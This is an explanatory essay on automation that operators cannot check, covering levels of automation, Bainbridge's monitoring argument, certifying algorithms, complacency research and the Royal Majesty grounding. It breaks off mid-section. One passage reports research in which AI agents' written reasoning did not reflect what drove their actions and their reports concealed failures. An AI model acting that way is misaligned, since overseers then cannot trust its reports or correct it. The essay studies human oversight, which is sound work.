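# Automation that users cannot check, and how operators lose engagement and the power to decide

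## What does it mean that users cannot check an automated system?

Automation is the use of machines and computers to do work that people would otherwise do, usually because the machine is faster, cheaper or more accurate. It rarely removes people altogether. Airliners with autopilots still carry pilots, chemical plants under computer control still have control room staff, and courts that use software to estimate the risk of reoffending still have judges. These people, called operators, use or supervise the automated system, and their employers and the public expect them to step in when it makes a mistake.

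That expectation makes sense only if the operator can recognise an error. An output is checkable if its user has the time, knowledge and evidence to judge whether it is correct. Many automated systems produce outputs that their users cannot check, and some of their mistakes are silent errors, which are wrong outputs with no visible sign of failure. People who work with such systems tend to lose engagement, meaning active attention to the substance of the task, as distinct from clicking, prompting or approving. They may lose it while formally remaining in charge.

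### From choosing to being informed

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, describes the person's part in an automated system as supervision, which he divides into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stress that automation changes people's work and does not merely remove some of it.

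How much it changes depends on the degree of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale in a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a version with nine levels:

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
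| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Ranks the alternatives | Choosing, with the ranking in view |
| 4 | Recommends one way | Taking it or finding another |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Objecting in time |
| 7 | Chooses, acts and reports | Reading the report |
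| 8 | Chooses, acts and reports only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4 the person chooses, but from fewer options as the level rises. At level 4 the machine recommends a single option, and the person sees the alternatives only by looking for them. At level 5 the person approves the machine's choice. At level 6 silence counts as approval, so the machine proceeds whether the operator agrees or is distracted. From level 7 the person at most learns what the machine has done. An override, which is a person's decision to replace the machine's output with another, is simple at level 4, but at level 6 the person has to make it before the machine acts. Sheridan raises this worry about time for air traffic controllers who would wait for an alert instead of watching the screen continuously. After the alert, the controller has to drop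 another task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft, and there may not be enough time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea of levels to AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through many steps towards a goal. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator here is someone who directs all the work, a narrower sense than the one used above. An approver gets involved only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

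Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before each step. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers. Neither scale measures whether people can judge what they are asked to approve. At Sheridan's level 5, one person may be able to confirm the recommendation in a minute while another has no information to judge it by.

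### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators end up with no basis for checking an automated system. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical production, where computers had taken over routine control. The operators' remaining job was to monitor the system and, if it went wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

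Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, Bainbridge observed, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

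Even an operator with perfect attention would have to know what correct behaviour looks like. In batch production, variables such as temperature follow a set path over time, so a reading that is right at noon may be wrong at one o'clock. A screen could show the target values, but a computer that can generate those values can also compare the readings with them, and the operator is left wondering whether the computer is working properly.

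Trained people can lack this knowledge at the moment they need it. Sheridan gives the example of Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. While correcting the descent, the pilot flying caused the autothrottle to enter a mode that did not control airspeed. Neither he, the pilot monitoring, nor an observer in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and its landing gear and tail struck the seawall.

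Bainbridge then argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, taking in more dimensions and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable".

Bainbridge concluded that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions has "an impossible task", because the operator has no clear standard to check them against. The plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not adequate for the job. If the operator disagrees with the computer, the disagreement rests on that same human judgement, so it gives no clear reason to prefer one answer to the other.

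"Impossible" is the right word for repeating the machine's reasoning as it runs, but an operator who cannot do that can still catch some failures. Someone who could never have worked out the best temperature for a reactor can still see that the vessel is leaking. Much therefore depends on whether failures are visible. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and she warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for a drifting variable until the drift is beyond control. She also accepted that if a person must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a pace that the person can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient.

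Bainbridge's argument assumed that the decisions could be written down as rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents, whose monitors are arguably worse off. A chemical plant has target values, but a long report or a piece of software often has no single correct answer, so the reviewer lacks ground truth, an agreed right answer to score the output against. The agent also generates plans, intermediate results and calls to other programs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Feng and colleagues make a point close to Bainbridge's, that involving users may introduce errors the agent would have avoided on its own when the information is too complex for them to understand.

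### Ways of checking, and what blocks them

A user can judge whether an output is right in roughly five ways: redo the work, follow the reasoning behind it, test a certificate (evidence delivered with the answer that confirms it without repeating the work), wait for the outcome, or consult the system's track record.

Checking a system's output by redoing the work takes the same knowledge as the original task and often more time than the user has. It also brings back the work the machine was meant to save. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Skimming the output isn't enough either. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), text generators produce plausible text, but readers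 cannot establish that it is reliable by inspecting its surface. Every reader who wants to verify an argument has to reconstruct it, even though the author structured it only once.

Users can check a system with less effort by following its reasons, provided those reasons are available and are the real ones. Many systems return only a result. Language models do write out reasoning, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which that reasoning did not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. In another study they review, experienced software developers still treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

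Users can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather by waiting a day. Waiting does not help when the action is irreversible or the result takes ten years, and some outcomes never appear. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

Users who cannot check a system's output are left with its track record. A track record can only be established if the correct answers in past cases are known, and it describes average performance, whereas the user must decide a particular case. Operators still rely on it. *Human control of AI systems*, a review of supervisory control, links longer periods of good performance to greater trust, and notes that operators may then set aside their own experienced judgment.

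Cost underlies several of these obstacles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it with two curves. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying the result. Some verification is then not worth its cost, even though it is technically possible. On this account, generative AI's early successes were concentrated in chatbots and image generation because people can judge those outputs at a glance, but as tasks get longer, competitive pressure favours deploying the output unverified. The model is theoretical, but it explains why an output that can be checked in a laboratory may be uncheckable at work.

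*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) expresses the same obstacle as a formula for human effort, in which E is the size of a task, n is the share of it that is novel, and c is the effort needed to review each unit of output. Fixing routine bugs involves little novelty, and automatic tests can check the result, so human effort stays roughly constant as the task grows. Standard reports are just as routine, but a person has to read them because no test can check them, so effort grows as c × E. For frontier research or product strategy, where people must both specify what they want and verify what they get, effort grows as (n + c) × E. In the routine cases, then, a person's workload rises with the machine's output when only a person can check it.

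Even a successful check is of little use if the person cannot act on it. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, an article on military AI, divides human control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. Opacity reduces understanding, high volume and a fast pace use up the time, and irreversible actions remove the capacity to intervene. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

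### Answers that come with a certificate

Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely what a user needs in order to confirm an answer without trusting the program that produced it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a user who enters x, receives y, and is "at the mercy of the program" because they usually cannot tell whether y is correct. A certifying algorithm returns y together with a witness, or certificate, w. A separate and much simpler program, or a person, then examines x, y and w and accepts the answer only if w proves that y is correct for x.

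Their introductory example concerns graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. The Algorithm Design Manual Solution Wiki's *7.15* presents the same problem as a dinner party. A host has a list of guests and a list of the pairs who are enemies, and wants to know whether everyone can sit at two tables with no enemies together. A conventional program answers yes or no, and the host can only choose whether to believe it.

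Suppose a host asks a program whether guests can be seated at two tables so that no one shares a table with an enemy. A certifying program gives the host a way to check its answer. If the answer is yes, it provides a seating plan, and the host checks that each feuding pair is at separate tables. If the answer is no, it provides a ring of an odd number of guests, each feuding with the next. For example, Ana is feuding with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with David, David with Eva, and Eva with Ana. If Ana sits at table one, Ben must sit at table two, Carla at table one, David at table two, and Eva at table one with Ana. Starting Ana at table two leads to the same conflict, and moving guests outside the ring doesn't help. The host only has to check that the five feuds are on the list, that they form a ring, and that five is an odd number.

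Without the ring, a "no" would be very hard to confirm, because the host would have to rule out all 2ⁿ ways of dividing n guests. Chakrabarty (2021) remarks in lecture notes on the problem that reading such evidence for a graph of 1,000 points would take centuries. This is an underestimate, because the number of divisions has about 300 digits.

The program finds the ring while seating the guests. It seats one guest, sends that guest's enemies to the other table, sends their enemies back to the first, and so on, recording whose feud placed each person. If some guests have no link to anyone seated, it starts again with one of them. It then looks for a feud within a table. If it finds one, it traces both enemies' placements back to the same starting guest. Because the two sit at the same table, their chains are either both even or both odd in length, so the combined length is even, and the feud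 between the pair makes it odd. The program drops any stretch the chains share from both, which leaves a ring with an odd number of feuds.

A theorem guarantees that whenever the seating is impossible, the party contains an odd ring, but the host does not need to know the theorem. The host only needs to understand why an odd ring makes the seating impossible, which is easy to see. McConnell and colleagues insist that users should easily understand why the witness, here the odd ring, proves the answer, in addition to having a simple procedure for checking it.

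This work was prompted partly by a bug described in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011). In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a software library, added a program to test whether a graph can be drawn on a plane with no lines crossing. They had tried it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had wrongly declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it. They took some days to find the bug. The wrong "no" had looked exactly like a correct one, and the drawing exposed it by serving, in effect, as a certificate for the opposite answer. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that its user can easily check.

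McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms and prove that any deterministic program can be made to certify its answers in a weak sense. However, their construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct. Checkers can also be faulty. Alkassar and colleagues found that a published checker for a matching problem left out a necessary test. They recommend formally proving that checkers are correct, which is practical because checkers are short.

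The most demanding certificates are formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which checks every step mechanically, however long the proof is. A user who gets such a proof from an AI system therefore relies on the proof checker and not on the AI. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) raises the concern that if the proof is too long for people to read, they are back to trusting the system they wanted to evaluate. This seems mistaken, because they only have to read the statement of the theorem, to make sure that it expresses the question at issue.

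A judge who receives only a risk score, such as 7 out of 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending, can confirm that the age and previous convictions in the file are correct but has no way to confirm the score itself. If the score means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, it is consistent with whatever the defendant goes on to do. Statisticians can test the scoring system by following a large group to see whether about 60 in every 100 people with this score reoffend, but the judge still cannot tell whether the system has missed something about this defendant. A judge can therefore be responsible for a decision without the practical power to evaluate the advice behind it.

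### Two reasons to stop checking

Operators may disengage because they cannot evaluate the outputs, or because the outputs are right so often that evaluating them seems pointless. A rough calculation separates these two reasons. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss avoided by finding the error, and k the effort the check takes, in the same units as L. Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than k.

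Checking a bare risk score has almost no chance of finding an error, so diligence achieves little however often the score is wrong. Checking a pocket calculator is likely to find any error, since anyone can redo the sum, but errors are very rare. If a system errs once in 1,000 outputs, each missed error loses £5,000, and a check finds every error, then a check is worth £5 on average. An employee who needs half an hour for it will be tempted to skip it. If each missed error loses £5 million instead, the same check is worth £5,000, but the employee's daily experience of the system, one correct output after another, is the same.

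The usual terms obscure this difference. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises the definitions as generally requiring a person who monitors, a rate of monitoring below some norm, and a resulting failure of performance. Automation bias means following automated advice, or treating its absence as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of searching for evidence oneself. Both terms place the fault with the operator, which is fair when the operator neglected a working check, but closer monitoring would not have found errors in output that could not be checked.

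The two causes also call for different measures. A certificate raises d, but it does not relieve the boredom of a host who has already confirmed a thousand correct seating plans. Each cause can also worsen the other. An operator who cannot evaluate outputs will count silent errors as successes, so the system appears more reliable than it is. If an operator stops checking a reliable system, they gradually lose the knowledge needed to check it, and can no longer check outputs that they once could.

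## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Skipping checks on a reliable system can be a reasonable way to save effort. But boredom and competing demands on attention can lead people to skip far more checks than is reasonable, even when a quick and effective check is available.

### What a check costs and saves

Under the checking inequality, p × d × L > k, a check can stop being worth its cost as a system improves. For example, a clerk might approve payments that a program has prepared. A check catches 70 per cent of errors (d), each uncaught error loses £1,000 (L), and the check takes £5 worth of the clerk's time (k). A check saves an average of £7 if the program makes one error in 100 payments (p), but only £0.70, much less than the check costs, if it makes one in 1,000. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ (0.7 × 1,000), or one error in 140 payments.

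Making a program more accurate can therefore let more errors through. At one error in 100, a batch of 1,000 payments contains ten errors, of which the clerk catches seven and misses three. If engineers halve the error rate, a check saves only £3.50 on average, less than the £5 it costs, so the clerk stops checking and all five errors get through. The firm still gains because its combined losses and checking costs fall from £8,000 to £5,000, but two more errors affect customers.

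This assumes that the clerk cares about the firm's money as much as the firm does. In practice the operator bears k, while other people often bear most of L. If the clerk feels only a tenth of the loss, perhaps as a reprimand, the clerk's break-even error rate rises to one in 14. At error rates between one in 140 and one in 14, checking is worthwhile for everyone taken together but not for the clerk.

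Small amounts of effort do seem to matter. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The extra effort was in making the correction, but an operator has to count it as part of k, since finding an error is useless if nobody fixes it.

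*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) uses an economic model to explain why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. People in the model plan for different contingencies but can process only limited information. They are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the right action in it has little to do with the right action in normal times, and if each person's preparation is worth more when others prepare too. The operator of a reliable machine faces at least the first two conditions, because failures are rare and taking over by hand is very different from watching a screen. The model does not establish that operators reason this way, but it shows that people can neglect rare failures without being lazy or stupid.

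The checking inequality also leaves out the benefit of learning about the error rate, p, from each check. The clerk who stops checking when the rate is one in 1,000 will not notice if a software update raises it to one in 50.

### What a clean record proves

People usually judge a system's reliability from experience, and a long run without trouble feels like strong evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone confirmed that the system was right in each case.

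Suppose a system has produced 300 outputs and someone has confirmed that all of them are correct. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049, and at higher error rates the chance would be smaller still. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This is an example of the rule of three. After n correct cases and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at the same confidence level, is about 3/n. Showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 outputs therefore requires about 3,000 confirmed successes. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them.

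Operators usually have a record of 300 outputs in which nobody noticed an error, rather than 300 confirmed successes. That record limits the rate of errors that someone would notice to 1 per cent, but the actual error rate could be higher. If the operator examined every output and would have caught 70 per cent of errors, the limit on the actual error rate is about 1.4 per cent, which is little different. If the errors are mostly silent and the operator would have caught only one in 100, the limit is 100 per cent, so the record doesn't rule out any error rate. A system that was wrong in one case out of ten would then have about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a noticed error.

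Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning about red-teaming, in which testers search an AI system for weaknesses. Testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

Checking less weakens the evidence further. An operator who examines one output in ten has made only 30 checks after 300 outputs. If those checks find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the error rate. The operator's confidence may well keep growing with every output, whether or not it was checked.

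### Attention to a steady machine

Pilots and control room staff have less choice about whether to check than the operators described so far, since their employers instruct them to keep watching, and many of them try. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose participants watched a pointer step round a blank dial and had to report its rare double steps. Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans, which would mean that no amount of selection or training could produce an operator who never lapses. Most jobs don't demand perfection, though. A plant operator can safely look away for a minute if faults take ten minutes to become dangerous.

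Vigilance experiments usually give people one thing to watch. Most operators have several, so the important question is which ones they neglect. Bainbridge asserted that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, but she cited no experiment that tested this.

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the idea with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. In some conditions reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, through four 30-minute sessions,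 and in others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation with variable reliability. In a further test, monitoring was the participants' only task, and they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or not, so they were able to recognise a failure. They missed failures when they had other work to do and the automation's behaviour gave them no reason to monitor it.

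This does not quite match the checking inequality, which predicts less checking of good automation than of bad, because the experiment compared steady automation with changing automation. A plausible explanation is that people who see reliability change keep revising their estimate of it, while people who see no change settle on an estimate and turn to something else. Bainbridge had already rejected the idea of making reliable equipment fail now and then to keep operators alert, arguing that they would stop trusting the system.

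Automation in laboratory experiments has to fail fairly often to give researchers something to measure, but equipment in real cockpits fails much less often. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) addressed this with two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring an automated system. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that Scerbo supervised, reports two similar studies. Participants watched a simulated aviation display for failures, and in the second study the automation failed only once in three sessions.

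Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Participants monitored a highly reliable system less and less well as they gained experience with it. They also did worse when the display was more demanding to monitor, which fits the inequality, since checking a demanding display takes more effort and is less likely to succeed. Trust increased with reliability, and monitoring deteriorated as trust increased. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, but the influence could also run the other way, because participants who rarely looked would have seen few faults and so had little reason for distrust. A test with a single failure is also a coarse measure of any one person, who either catches it or doesn't, though it resembles real work, in which an operator may meet one serious failure in years.

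In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined research on complacency with work on automated advice. Researchers had treated automation bias as a kind of decision bias, a mental shortcut people take when making decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on attention, much as complacency does, and that the two overlap. In their model, both result from how the person, the situation and the automation interact.

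On this account, tracking and fuel management in the flight simulations need constant adjustment, so they draw the operator's attention away from a display that almost never requires action. The operator then looks at the display less often, or looks without taking much in. This habit seems justified because nothing goes wrong most of the time. If a failure does occur, the operator may miss it, and a missed failure cannot reduce trust unless the operator later learns of its consequences.

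### Is sparse monitoring a failing?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected to the word "complacency". A person with several instruments has to check them in turn. Even an ideal operator would look less often at an instrument that seldom needs attention, and would sometimes miss a fault that appeared between looks, so a missed fault does not prove negligence. To call operators complacent, a researcher would first have to work out how often an ideal operator would have looked and then show that these operators looked less often.

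Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this calculation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then finds the pattern with the lowest penalty. The optimal pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which suggests a real shortcoming. But these participants became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made them less so. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Their result depends on the penalties they assigned, and a different penalty for a missed failure could change the optimum.

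There is some evidence that people who monitor automation poorly are not just putting their attention to better use on other tasks. If they were, they should do well at those tasks. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while doing a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand, in two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at both monitoring and tracking. However, the high scorers may have been inattentive in general, since scores on the questionnaire correlated at 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with a measure of everyday mental lapses.

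A sampling model measures monitoring by how often people look, but someone can read a number from a display every hour and still overlook the warning beside it. Counting glances would make this operator appear diligent. Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention covers this case, in which the operator looks but doesn't notice.

Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed failure doesn't prove the operator was at fault, because an operator who samples sensibly will still miss some. That is less reassuring to anyone who relies on the operator to catch a rare failure. What is sensible also depends on whose losses are counted, so a pattern of monitoring that is optimal for an officer who wants to get through a watch with little effort can be far from optimal for the passengers.

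### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At midday on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 34 hours later it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the weather was clear, the sea was calm, and fatigue was not a factor.

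The ship's autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the receiver's antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and current that were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot and flagged them as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

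The receiver gave some warning of the error. It chirped for one second and then showed the letters SOL and DR, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The letters stayed on its small screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers had seen them before and knew what they meant, but they read coordinates from the receiver for their hourly plots without noticing the letters, and saw them only after the ship had grounded.

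The master required the hourly plots as a check on the navigation, but they could not have revealed this error. The officers were plotting the same GPS positions that the autopilot was using, so the chart and the autopilot were bound to agree. An automatic alarm had a similar weakness. It sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading instruments, and the alarm stayed silent. In terms of the inequality, each hourly plot took k and had a d of zero.

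The bridge had a much better check, a second receiver called Loran-C that calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land. Near the American coast, the officers expected the two receivers to agree to within about 500 metres. By the time of the grounding they differed by at least 15 miles, and Loran-C was right. The error had built up at an average of about half a mile an hour, so a comparison at almost any time on the second day should have exposed it.

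The chief officer testified that he compared the receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found their positions only about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The second officer, who had the last watch, said he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

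The NTSB suggested that after three and a half years of reliable service from the GPS, the officers may have thought it unnecessary to use two independent sources. They had seen the GPS fail, but those failures were obvious because the map on the radar screen jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. Four months before the accident, the company moved the antenna to reduce these failures, and the crew then complained much less often. The officers therefore had good evidence that obvious failures were now rare, but no evidence about failures that were hard to notice.

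On the last evening, the crew could see signs of trouble from the bridge. At about 6.45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not confirm it by eye in the glare of the setting sun, but the GPS showed the ship on course, and he told the master that they had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. After 8.30 p.m. lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 10.10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and at 10.25 the ship struck the shoal.

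The second officer had heard the lookouts' reports and knew that a buoy was missing, but he gave more weight to the electronic map, so inattention alone does not explain that evening. This is automation bias. The officers' failure to read the letters on the GPS receiver is closer to complacency, so they showed both on one voyage. The NTSB described them as "sailing the map display".

An accident report cannot show how often crews behave like this, and the officers had reasons to present their conduct favourably. The NTSB blamed the design of the bridge equipment and the company's training as well as the officers. The second officer had received three weeks of instruction on the job, but no formal course on the navigation system and no test. The shallow-water alarm was also still at zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the crew's normal setting of three metres beneath the keel. At the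 normal setting it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

STN Atlas had warned in its navigation instructions for the system that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing equipment that worked faultlessly. It proposed that the next stage of development should automate the supervision too.

The check the officers neglected would have taken little effort. Three and a half years contain about 30,700 hours. If the officers had compared the two receivers once an hour throughout that period and prevented only this accident, the comparisons would have been worthwhile at any cost up to about $228 each. That figure relies on hindsight, since most ships did not run aground in those years, but glancing at a second receiver takes so little time that the check would have been worthwhile even if the accident had been many times less likely.

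## If a person can only accept or reject the answer, who decides?

The officers of the Royal Majesty had other ways to find their position and could have steered by them. Many operators have fewer options, because a program gives them a finished answer that they can only accept or reject. They formally make the decision, but the program has already done most of the work of reaching it, and they may know too little about that work to disagree.

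### The user as data gatherer and filter

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, then at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center, analysed a hypothetical computer consultant. He thought commercial pressure would favour systems of this kind. The user starts a session and the program takes over. It prompts the user for data, which the user collects and enters. It then gives a solution, perhaps with a justification if the user requests one. The user either acts on the solution or overrides it.

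Woods observed that designers here were using a person to connect the machine to the world, whereas they usually ask how to connect a machine to its user. Someone had to gather the machine's data and carry out its decisions. The user also had to filter out bad solutions, because the machine was usually but not always correct.

The program gave the user little help with filtering its answers. It often listed several possible answers with a confidence figure for each, and the user had to decide whether to act on the most likely answer or the one most dangerous to ignore. Many of the methods behind these figures could only rank the answers, but the display made the gaps between the figures look meaningful. Woods quotes an account of an engineer using a program to design integrated circuits. The program did the whole job except for five wires it could not place, and the engineer was supposed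 to finish. He did not know why the program had put anything where it had, so he had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

Developers expected some users to resist, but treated this as a problem with the user rather than the program. One proposed remedy was to package the program with other useful functions, such as report writing. Another was to let physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program did not use them, which might have made the physicians feel consulted without giving those facts any influence on the answer.

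Woods argued that this arrangement could put users in a responsibility-authority double bind, in which they are responsible for the outcome but have no practical power to judge or change the machine's answer. He expected some users to always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call it unreliable. He expected others to give up the decision and never override the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

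People who refer a problem to a human specialist rarely face this double bind, because they generally hand over both authority and responsibility. When the consultant is a computer, it supplies the answer, but the user remains responsible for what happens. Woods reported that researchers had already observed the double bind with simpler decision aids and in a 1976 evaluation of a Hoogovens steel mill.

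Users could check the machine's answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the two answers, if they had kept the skill to do so. Woods had doubts about this too, because it gives the user and the machine the same job, when they might achieve more by contributing different things.

### Telling right from wrong, and daring to override

Woods suggested analysing the filtering task with signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect how well a person filters. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person requires before rejecting a solution, and it depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

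A worked example shows how the two combine to produce the double bind. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and the operator's suspicion varies along one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. For a weak judge, wrong answers are on average one standard deviation more suspicious than right ones, so the two curves overlap heavily. For a strong judge, the gap is three standard deviations. Each judge rejects any answer whose suspicion level is above a threshold, which the judge sets to minimize the expected harm from mistakes.

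| Cost of mistakes to the operator | Weak judge rejects | Strong judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong override costs the same as a missed error | 4% of wrong answers, 0.3% of right ones | 78% of wrong answers, 1% of right ones |
| A wrong override costs 100 times as much as a missed error | Almost nothing | 22% of wrong answers, almost no right ones |
| A missed error costs 100 times as much as a wrong override | Over 99% of wrong answers, 97% of right ones | 99% of wrong answers, 24% of right ones |

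When accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the weak judge accepts 96 per cent of wrong answers. This is its best available policy, because right answers are so common that even most of the suspicious ones are right. When one mistake is worse than the other, the weak judge behaves like one of Woods's two users and accepts everything or rejects nearly everything. The strong judge also accepts more or rejects more, but it still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

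Telling weak judges to be more sceptical only changes their criterion, so they catch more errors but also reject many more right answers. To catch more errors without rejecting more right answers, they need better sensitivity, which depends on their knowledge and on what the machine shows them. Woods noted in 1985 that researchers knew very little about what makes people good at filtering another decision maker's solutions.

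### Pilots who planned around storms

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987), Roth, Bennett and Woods studied technicians who used an expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from specialists. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy compared three versions of one program to see how the design affected users' decisions.

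Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each decided how to handle bad weather on four simulated flights. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each flight. All the pilots could draw their own routes, so they had more freedom than the user of Woods's consultant.

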